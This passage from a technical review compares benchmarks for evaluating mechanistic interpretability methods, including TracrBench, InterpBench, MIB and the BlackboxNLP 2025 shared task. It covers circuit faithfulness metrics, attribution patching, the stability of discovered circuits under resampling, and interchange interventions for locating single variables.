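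Compiled networks are also unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable has its own direction, which lines up with one of the numbers in the residual stream, so a researcher can read the variables off directly. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

There were also too few of these networks at first, because RASP programs are hard to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write them. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 57 of 101 programs right, mostly easy ones, but it got 96% right when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. They expected newer models to do better. After writing the missing programs by hand, they published 121 programs with their compiled networks, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Other groups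 generated many random programs, but Thurnherr and Scheurer point out that these are often hard to understand and don't resemble realistic algorithms.

They recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, but one that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, so failing on the collection would count against a method. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might depend on something that only trained networks have. ACDC's scores support this doubt, because with corrupted inputs the algorithm did reasonably well on GPT-2 small, a trained network, but failed on a compiled network that reverses lists.

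### Training a network around a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build networks with both a known circuit and realistic weights. They use gradient descent to train a new, slightly larger network to follow the circuit of a compiled one. Each head and MLP layer in the compiled network is matched to one in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, while compiled networks usually have one or two, so some of its heads are unmatched and should stay outside the circuit.

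The training objective has three terms. Let *b* be an input, *y* its correct output, and *s* a second input that provides replacement values.

- *Behaviour*: the difference between *y* and network(*b*). The network has to do the task.
- *Interchange*: the difference between plan(*b*, with component *V* set to its value on *s*) and network(*b*, with the partner of *V* set to its value on *s*). The two have to react in the same way when the researcher makes the same swap in both.
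- *Strictness*: the difference between *y* and network(*b*, with *U* set to its value on *s*), where *U* is any component outside the circuit. Swapping such a component must not change the answer.

The interchange term trains the network to pass the test described in the background section. Geiger and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022, and Gupta and colleagues added the strictness term because the older version lets components outside the circuit affect the output. Suppose the plan computes 3*x* + 2 in a single step, and the new network has three components, A, B and C, of which only A belongs to the circuit. The network could learn to compute 3*x* + 2 in A, add *x* in B and subtract *x* in C. For *x* = 1 the output is 5, as it should be. Giving A its value for *x* = 4 changes the output to 14, as it does in the plan, so the network satisfies both the behaviour and interchange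 terms. But giving B its value for *x* = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, and the strictness term penalizes this change because B is outside the circuit.

In networks trained without the strictness term, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the answers. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks with the term until the networks passed every swap in the validation data. In later measurements, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. Swapping the worst component changed it in 9% of cases.

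Later networks had to meet a harder condition, in which a random half of the outside components were swapped together instead of one at a time. This discouraged the networks from learning backups, components that take over only when something else has failed.

Even a strictly trained network can use a component outside its circuit if that component adds the same fixed amount for every input. Swapping the component's value for one from another input then changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) does. In the network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

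When Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the planted circuit with its average value, the network that computes the share of "x" gave no outputs within 0.05 of the right answer. About 84% stayed within 0.25, which is still a large error because the answers only range from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute such drops in accuracy to the unusual activations caused by replacing many components at once, and they expect the same in any realistic network. The networks that classify tokens did much better, with 63% to 100% of answers still correct.

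### The collection and its realism

InterpBench now contains 86 networks. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, 59 from TracrBench and 26 written by GPT-4. Their tasks include removing repeated tokens, counting how often each token occurs and detecting spam by its keywords. The remaining network does the indirect object task with a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. One part detects the repeated name, and a second passes this information to a third, which raises the scores of every other name. This network has 6 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, so it is much smaller than GPT-2 small.

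To check whether the InterpBench networks are realistic, Gupta and colleagues compared them with networks of the same size that had learned the same tasks from examples. For the program that computes the share of "x", the KL divergence from the weight distribution of the ordinarily trained network was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC with many thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average values and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies for the InterpBench networks correlated at 0.80 with those for the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled ones. The circuits in InterpBench networks were also somewhat harder for ACDC to recover than those in compiled networks.

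These results show that the new networks no longer have the strange weights of compiled ones, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the circuits are realistic. Networks trained without the strictness term looked slightly more natural on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), although they don't properly contain the planned circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to interpret, but a measure that can't detect whether the circuit is present can't be used to judge whether it resembles a learned one. The ordinary networks in the comparison are also tiny and trained on a single toy task.

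### Ranking the search methods

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 main networks and calculated the area under the curve for each. Besides ACDC, they tested two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns which nodes to keep and one that learns which edges. They also tested edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients, and a variant with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points for a better estimate.

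The table compares the other four methods with ACDC. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues follow a convention in which a small effect starts at 0.56 and a large one at 0.71.

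| Compared with ACDC | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

They conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both kinds of subnetwork probing and can't be distinguished from attribution patching with integrated gradients. But ACDC's advantage over edge-based probing, though statistically significant, is negligible in size and slightly smaller than its advantage over attribution patching with integrated gradients. The effect sizes suggest that these three methods are close together at the top, with node-based probing clearly behind them and plain attribution patching last. The order varies between tasks. On the network that labels words by whether their length is odd or even,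 every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

The 2023 comparison could not establish this, because ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally on its handful of tasks. But two features of the test may have widened the gaps between methods. Node-based probing doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever the method kept the nodes at both ends, which probably added many false edges. Gradients in the InterpBench networks are also very small, possibly because the networks were trained until they made no mistakes. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results of subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which rely on gradients. If they are right, part of the ranking reflects how the networks were trained and would not apply to a language model.

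### Can a written circuit stand in for a learned one?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis. They argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in a tiny network that does one thing, nobody should trust it on a state-of-the-art language model. They don't claim that results on InterpBench predict results on large models. Their modest claim is mostly reasonable, but the small gradients could make a method fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't exist elsewhere.

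Passing the test means less because the planted tasks are simple. More than half of the 59 programs from TracrBench apply a fixed function, such as a cosine or a cube root, to each number separately. RASP can do this in a single elementwise step, which Tracr turns into one MLP layer, so there is hardly any circuit to find. At least six of the 16 networks in the ranking also process each word separately, for example by abbreviating it or classifying it as positive or negative according to its emojis. The indirect object circuit was interesting because it moves information between positions, which these tasks don't require.

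Each network also does only one task. A language model has to fit thousands of abilities into the same components, which is probably why its features overlap. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on their networks because the networks have too few features for a meaningful result. Other researchers have since made synthetic data for testing sparse autoencoders.

InterpBench has a planted circuit for the indirect object task and GPT-2 small has a learned one, so the two can be compared directly. In the planted version, swapping any one part of the circuit changes at least 48% of the answers, while swapping anything outside it changes practically none. In GPT-2 small, swapping a head from the published circuit changes only 2.8% of answers on average. The average for components outside the circuit is 0.9%, and some of them have a larger effect than some of the heads inside it.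 Part of this contrast comes from the design, since each part of the planted circuit occupies a whole layer. The published circuit may also be wrong in places. Still, a circuit is much easier for a search method to find when only a few components affect the answers.

Redundancy probably explains some of the difference. GPT-2 small has backups for its name movers, while InterpBench's training is designed to discourage backups, which would make the list of correct components incomplete. The strictness term makes the ground truth reliable, but it also removes one of the difficulties a good search method has to handle.

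A person who writes a circuit decides in advance what its parts are, but a network trained without that constraint may not divide a task into steps that a programmer would recognize. Fairly mild pressure from gradient descent had already changed how the sorting network stored a variable, and Casper's second network had memorized shapes instead of learning his program. InterpBench's strict training prevents a network from arriving at a different solution, so the benchmark can show whether a method recovers a tidy mechanism but not whether it would work on a messier one.

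Some of these limits could be reduced by building networks that contain many circuits at once, or circuits made of directions within a head's output rather than whole heads, as Gupta and colleagues propose. Both changes would reproduce some of the overlap found in real models. Until such networks exist, planted circuits are most useful for catching methods that fail on easy cases, and choosing between the methods that pass requires tests on ordinary language models. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues included both kinds of test in MIB, which uses an InterpBench network alongside ordinary language models.

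## Scoring circuits in ordinary language models

Nobody has a correct list of heads and edges for an ordinary language model, so researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else and checking how closely the output matches that of the full model. If the match is close, they call the circuit faithful. Faithfulness depends on several choices about how to measure it, and research groups have made those choices differently.

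### Why earlier scores were hard to compare

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on what replaces the ablated parts. As in the InterpBench networks, a component outside the circuit may add the same amount for every input. Only zero ablation removes that amount, so the same circuit can look faithful under mean ablation and unfaithful under zero ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and that changing it can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Seth and colleagues add that each group built its own choice of ablation into its code, so nobody could compare numbers across papers.

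Researchers also used the word "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted to find only the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The two aims lead to different circuits for indirect object identification, because GPT-2 small has attention heads that make the correct name less likely. Mueller and colleagues found that many studies mixed the aims, for example by searching for every influential part and then scoring the result by how well it did the task.

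A good faithfulness score also doesn't show that the idea of a circuit fits the model. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether it does. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that these tests apply to one fixed circuit. The tests can therefore cast doubt on a published circuit, but they can't show whether the method that produced it would find the same circuit again or do well on another task.

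### What MIB holds fixed

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, standardizes these choices. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate a single variable. The circuit track uses four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose arithmetic and identifying indirect objects because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two kinds of multiple-choice question that hardly anyone had studied, because they worried that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may only be getting better at those tasks.

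| Task | Example | Private test items | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | the sentence with the apple | 1,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction | Llama |
| Simple multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| School science, easy | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
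| School science, hard | harder questions of the same kind | 586 | Llama |

The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an existing test for language models. The four main models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues left out most combinations in which the model does poorly at the task, because there is little point in searching for the mechanism of an ability that a model lacks. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions correctly. They also left out arithmetic for Qwen and Gemma, which read and write numbers one digit at a time. This leaves 11 combinations of task and model. They trained a fifth model, a small InterpBench network with a planted circuit for indirect objects.

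Each test item has a fixed counterfactual partner, which supplies the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. In one example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. In the partner sentence, Bob offers it instead. Such pairs isolate the parts of the model that depend on the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. In arithmetic, the partner has different numbers, and in the multiple-choice tasks it has different answer labels or a different order of answers.

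Researchers can look for circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and try them on a public test set. To enter the leaderboard, they upload their results, which the organizers' program scores on a private test set. In the indirect object task, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. MIB thus has the common task framework's public data, automatic scoring and hidden test set, but has two scores for circuits because of the two aims.

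### From one circuit to a score for a method

Both scores start from the faithfulness of a single circuit, *f*:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)).

Here *m* is a logit difference, normally between the right answer to the original input and the right answer to the counterfactual. "Nothing" means the model with every component ablated. As an invented example, suppose *m* is 3.3 for the full model, 0.1 with everything ablated and 2.5 for the circuit. Then *f* = 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the logit difference lost when everything is ablated. Wang and colleagues used the difference in *m* between the circuit and the full model. Mueller and colleagues prefer the ratio because 0 and 1 then mean the same thing for every model.

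Most search methods give each edge an importance score, and the researcher decides how many of the top edges to keep. Two methods could differ only because their users stopped at different points. MIB therefore requires nine circuits from each method, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges, and adds the full model as a tenth point. If *k* is the proportion of edges and *f*(*k*) the faithfulness of the circuit of that size, the two scores are

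CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, both from *k* = 0 to 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of *f*, and higher is better. It is meant for people who want to find the parts of the model that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and 0 is best. It suits people who want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas from the measured circuit sizes with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines.

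If *f* is 0 for every circuit with up to half the edges and 1 for the full model, CMD is 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Circuits made of randomly chosen edges do about as badly on MIB, scoring between 0.68 and 0.75. If *f* is instead 0 up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% onwards, CMD is 0.05 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075. That would be a respectable result on several of the tasks, although every circuit with 5% of the edges or fewer fails completely.

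CMD weights all proportions of edges equally, and small circuits cover only a small part of the range. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the five smallest circuits, with up to 2% of the edges, get about 3.4% together. But researchers usually want to study small circuits. The circuit that ACDC found for completing years in GPT-2 small had 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. A method could fail at this size and still rank near the top on CMD. A logarithmic scale for the proportion of edges would have given small circuits much more influence.

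Circuits that matched the full model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, but CPR can be higher because a circuit can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If the circuit in the earlier example leaves out the heads that work against the right name, its logit difference might rise from 2.5 to 4.9, and *f* would be 4.8 / 3.2 = 1.5. The best CPR for indirect objects in Gemma is 3.20. Since *f* is always 1 for the full model, some of the smaller circuits must have had an *f* above 3.20. Such circuits bring together parts that help with the task, but they don't describe well what Gemma does.

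The metric also affects which edges to keep. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the edges with the highest scores, so that harmful edges came last. For CMD, they kept the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Some methods choose whole components or single neurons instead of edges, so MIB needs a common measure of size. A neuron here means one number in a component's output vector. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a component counts as the same fraction of them:

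size of circuit = Σ (neurons of *u* in the circuit / all neurons of *u*), summed over the edges *u* → *v* in the circuit.

If a head in GPT-2 small has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit contains 192 of the 768 numbers in the head's output, the head counts as 25 edges. *k* is the total of these counts divided by the number of edges in the model.

The leaderboard gives each method a single figure by averaging its scores over tasks and models. It first passes each score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that one very high CPR can't dominate the average.

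### Estimating thousands of patches at once

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it and measure the change in *m*. Mueller and colleagues call this edge activation patching. It needs a separate run of the model for each edge and each input, and they left out any combination that would have taken more than a week.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. A gradient gives the slope of *m*, which is how fast it changes when an internal value changes slightly. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

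effect ≈ (output of *u* on the original − output of *u* on the counterfactual) × (slope of *m* with respect to the input of *v*).

The researcher runs the model on both inputs and computes the slopes for all edges together, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of edges. The estimate is exact if *m* changes linearly between the two inputs, but inaccurate when the change is curved. For example, if *m* = *a*², and *a* is 3 on the original input and 1 on the counterfactual, the true difference is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at *a* = 3 is 6, so attribution patching gives 2 × 6 = 12.

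Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. In the toy case, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, and 2 × 4 = 8 is correct. MIB includes two versions, each with five steps. One blends the input vectors of the two prompts and computes everything else from the result. The other blends the internal activations separately for each layer, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

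Mask learning searches for a circuit by training a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. The number determines how often or how fully the edge is ablated during training. The objective is to keep the model's output close to the original while pushing as many of these numbers as possible towards 0. Because training ablates many edges in the same run, it can account for edges that only matter together. The version in MIB, uniform gradient sampling, needed more than 80 gigabytes of graphics card memory for the larger models.

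The information flow routes method uses no interventions. It rates an edge from *u* to *v* as important if the vector *u* writes is very similar to the vector *v* reads.

### The results

The table shows the CMD of selected methods on the public test sets (lower is better). The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for recovering the edges of the planted circuit (higher is better). Patching methods used values from the counterfactual input unless otherwise noted.

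| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, simple multiple choice | Llama, easy science | AUROC, planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
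| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients on the inputs perform best overall. The method's advantage is clearer for CPR than for CMD. Averaging their published figures over all 11 combinations gives it a CPR of 1.56, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching. Its average CMD is 0.07, compared with 0.08, and most of that gap comes from one combination, indirect objects in Qwen. Someone who wants to copy the model's behaviour therefore gains little from the extra computation that integrated gradients require on most of these tasks.

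Attribution patching did much worse on most tasks when it used mean values instead of counterfactual ones. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB also scores circuits with counterfactual values, which gives an advantage to methods that search with them. MIB makes scores comparable by using the same ablation for every circuit, but its ranking could still change under a different one, as Miller and colleagues had warned.

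Methods that select neurons had poor CMDs throughout, probably because each component brings many outgoing edges with it and soon uses up the edge allowance. But the version with integrated gradients had the highest CPR for simple multiple choice in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87). Information flow routes did worse than random edges on the indirect-object task in Gemma and Llama, which suggests that similar vectors are weak evidence that one component uses another's output.

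Scores on the private test sets were mostly close to the public ones. The average CMD of integrated gradients on the inputs stayed at 0.07, and that of plain attribution patching rose slightly to 0.09. The one large exception was on the hard science questions, where the CPR of integrated gradients on the inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 that random edges get. Each test set has 586 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The CMD for the same questions stayed at 0.22, so either the edges chosen for CPR failed on new questions or something differed between the two evaluations.

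### Exact patching and the known circuit

Exact edge patching gave the most surprising results. The attribution methods are all meant to approximate it, so it should score best. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it had the best CMD (0.02) and the best CPR (2.30), but in Qwen its CMD on the same task was 0.49. On the planted circuit its AUROC was 0.28, which means that a true edge ranked above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 0.44 for random rankings.

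Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. It also measures the effect of each edge separately, and such effects may not add up when many edges are ablated together. Redundant edges, for example, look unimportant when patched one at a time. Mueller and colleagues note that mask learning, which considers many edges at once, wasn't the best method either.

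Neither explanation fully accounts for the result on the planted circuit. Using too few examples makes the scores noisy, but noise should move an AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Attribution patching also treats each edge separately, yet its edge-level versions scored between 0.71 and 0.81 on the same network. Part of the answer may be that the network is small. Random rankings should average 0.5, so the figure of 0.44 suggests that chance can shift these scores noticeably. Still, it is odd that estimates of a quantity scored so much better than the quantity itself, and a careful repetition with more examples would be worth the computing time.

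Other methods also rank differently on the planted circuit than they do by CMD. Integrated gradients on the inputs, the best method overall on language models, ties for sixth out of ten on the only network whose true circuit is known. Information flow routes get the same AUROC there, 0.71, although their CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is 14 times as high (0.42 against 0.03). Attribution patching with mean values comes second on the planted circuit but does badly on GPT-2.

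One possible reason is that the planted network is unusual. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their InterpBench networks, which may distort the scores of methods that use gradients. Plain attribution patching came clearly last in their comparison but did slightly better than integrated gradients on the inputs on MIB's planted network, so results differ even between two tests of this type. Another possible reason is that CMD and AUROC measure different things. A circuit with half of a model's edges can reproduce the model's behaviour while including thousands of edges that do nothing, which AUROC penalizes and CMD doesn't. A low CMD is therefore good evidence that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under this ablation, but much weaker evidence that each of its edges matters.

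### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for a shared task in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight methods that three teams entered in the circuit track. The teams all built on existing ideas but worked on different stages of the search.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from plain attribution patching and the two versions of integrated gradients. A plain average worked better than the minimum, the maximum or a weighted average. Their sequential ensemble starts edge pruning, a slower form of mask learning, from the scores produced by integrated gradients on the inputs. A hybrid averages the results of all four methods.

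Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to select edges for the circuit after scoring them. They found that an edge could have a positive score on some samples of a task and a negative one on others. They used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the training data, to identify edges whose scores kept the same sign, and discarded the rest. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges and filled the remainder with the edges with the largest effects in either direction. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy method of building the circuit with integer linear programming, which optimizes the whole selection at once.

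Brunello and colleagues scored paths from the input to the output. Ablating an edge disturbs every path that runs through it, but their method, isolating path effects, changes the messages between components so that only the effect of one path disappears.

The table below gives CMD and then CPR on the private test sets for the three combinations that both of the first two teams entered. Arad and colleagues label their baseline figures as private scores too, but these match the public scores in the MIB paper, so the baselines here come from Mueller and colleagues' private results.

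| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, simple multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching (baseline) | 0.01 / 2.39 | 0.48 / 1.20 | 0.35 / 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.61 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
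| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable signs and integer programming | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that ensembles and the removal of unstable edges are promising, but they find no clear winner. The hybrid has the highest CPR for indirect objects in both models. Its lead over exact patching on GPT-2 shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 when both scores come from the private set. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen, the baseline's published private score is higher than any entry's. This test has only 50 questions, and the baseline scored just 1.16 on the public version, so the difference may not mean much.

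These combinations left hardly any room for improvement on CMD. For indirect objects, the entries and the best baselines differ by about 0.01. That gap could hide a large difference between small circuits, because of how CMD weights circuit sizes, or it could be noise. The published tables have no margins of error.

Arad and colleagues' further claim that all entries matched or beat even the strongest baselines is too generous. The path method did very well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. The entry from Nikankin and colleagues had a CMD of 0.45 for simple multiple choice in Llama, against 0.14 for integrated gradients on the inputs. Yet its CPR there was 1.22, higher than the baseline's 0.95, so its circuits helped the model with the task without matching the model's behaviour.

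The contest didn't measure how much computing each method needs. This matters for ensembles, since the hybrid runs four methods to produce one circuit. The teams also left many combinations blank, and Arad and colleagues caution that the reason may be limited access to graphics cards before the deadline rather than the methods themselves. Arad and Belinkov helped create MIB and were members of Nikankin's team. A program calculated the scores, but the contest had no neutral referee, as DARPA had in NIST. The leaderboard stayed open for entries after the workshop.

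### Would another sample give the same circuit?

MIB tests a method's circuits on new examples, but it doesn't test whether the method would choose the same circuit from different training examples. Méloux and colleagues investigated this in 2026. They began by using exact patching in GPT-2 small to measure how much each edge's effect varies between sentences. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation is therefore real, because an edge matters more for some sentences than for others, and attribution patching adds more because it is an approximation.

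They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They built each version by drawing sentences at random from the original data, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, completing years and making verbs agree with their subjects, and the models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

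That was also the average result, 0.561. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling, the index rose to 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799 (they didn't paraphrase the agreement task). Surprisingly, new sentences changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. They suggest that resampling imitates the effect of having too little data. A second team repeating a study would probably generate new sentences, so 0.790 may be the better guide to whether its circuit would match the original. The circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply these methods to much larger models.

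Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. For the task of completing years in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration, which averaged the scores over sentences in the usual way and used mean values as replacements, gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another, which took the median score and used values from the counterfactual input, gave a circuit of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. The difference in size accounts for part of this low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one. Both circuits gave a different output from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so this measure of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either one.

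Some of this instability shouldn't worry people who study good circuits. For indirect objects, the circuits in the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs. Few researchers would accept such circuits as explanations, and it isn't surprising that a failed search produces a different circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues also count all edges equally, and they admit that there might be a stable core of edges even though others vary. They tested only attribution patching and its relatives. They expect similar instability in other methods, which also have to average over a limited dataset and then decide which edges to keep, but they have not measured it.

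They recommend that researchers report the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size would have to share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8. Resampling takes far more compute than a single search, but it needs no ground truth, so a benchmark like MIB could add it. Nikankin and colleagues already used similar information from bootstrapping, but only to choose better edges.

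By contrast, Seth and colleagues describe the circuits from attribution patching as highly stable across resamples. The difference could arise because their software, CircuitKIT, scores whole components and neurons instead of edges. The same heads may stay important while the connections between them change.

CircuitKIT also replaces the single faithfulness score with six checks. Two measure faithfulness, one using counterfactual values and the other using several kinds of ablation. The other four compare circuits from different samples, reword the prompts, compare the circuit with random ones of the same size, and test it on a related task. The results can show researchers why a circuit fails, for example because it works only under mean ablation. To rank methods, however, someone must decide how much each check should count.

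## Testing whether a method finds a single variable

A circuit doesn't show what information its parts pass to each other. Other benchmarks therefore score how well a method finds the part of an internal vector that plays the role of one variable in a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this approach. It compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact but a simpler description can still be useful.

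### Changing the carry in a sum

Mueller and colleagues use addition as an example in the second track of MIB. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. A causal model of this procedure has variables for the four digits, the carry and the result. An interchange intervention can test whether a language model does something similar:

1. Take 17 + 25 as the original input. Its carry is 1 and its answer is 42.
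2. Take 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. Its carry is 0, because 0 + 7 is less than 10.
3. In the causal model, keep the digits of 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the output is 32.
4. In the network, copy the features that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25.

If the network now outputs 32, it matches the causal model on this pair. If it still outputs 42, the swap had no effect. If it outputs 77, the swap brought over the whole answer to the other sum.

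Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same output after the swap. MIB leaves out inputs that the network gets wrong without any intervention.

### Choosing what to swap

An internal vector usually encodes several pieces of information at once, so the researcher has to swap only part of it. A featurizer re-expresses the vector in new coordinates. The researcher overwrites the coordinates that belong to the variable, converts the result back and runs the rest of the network.

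The simplest case uses one direction. Suppose the vector is (3, 1) on the original input and (1, 5) on the counterfactual, and the direction is *a* = (0.6, 0.8). Along *a*, the original has the value 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 and the counterfactual has 4.6. The swap adds the difference of 2 along *a*:

(3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6).

The new vector has the counterfactual's value along *a* and keeps the original's value in the perpendicular direction.

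Mueller and colleagues compare five ways of choosing the features:

- *Full vector*: swap everything.
- *Mask on raw dimensions*: learn a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector, which training pushes towards "swap" or "leave alone".
- *Mask on principal components*: first rotate the vector into the directions along which the activations vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA), then learn a mask over these.
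- *Mask on SAE features*: do the same with the features of GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two public collections of sparse autoencoders.
- *Distributed alignment search (DAS)*: learn the directions themselves. DAS starts from random perpendicular directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping along them makes the network give the causal model's output. The network's own weights don't change.

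The masks and DAS are both trained using the causal model's outputs. PCA and the sparse autoencoders derive their directions from activations alone, with no information about the target variable.

### Can one direction change the answer?

Before MIB, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared methods of this kind on 29 grammatical tasks. In one of them, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researchers swap a single direction at one word and one layer, then measure how far the model moves from "is" to "are":

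effect = log( [*p*(is) / *p*(are)] before the swap × [*p*(are) / *p*(is)] after the swap ).

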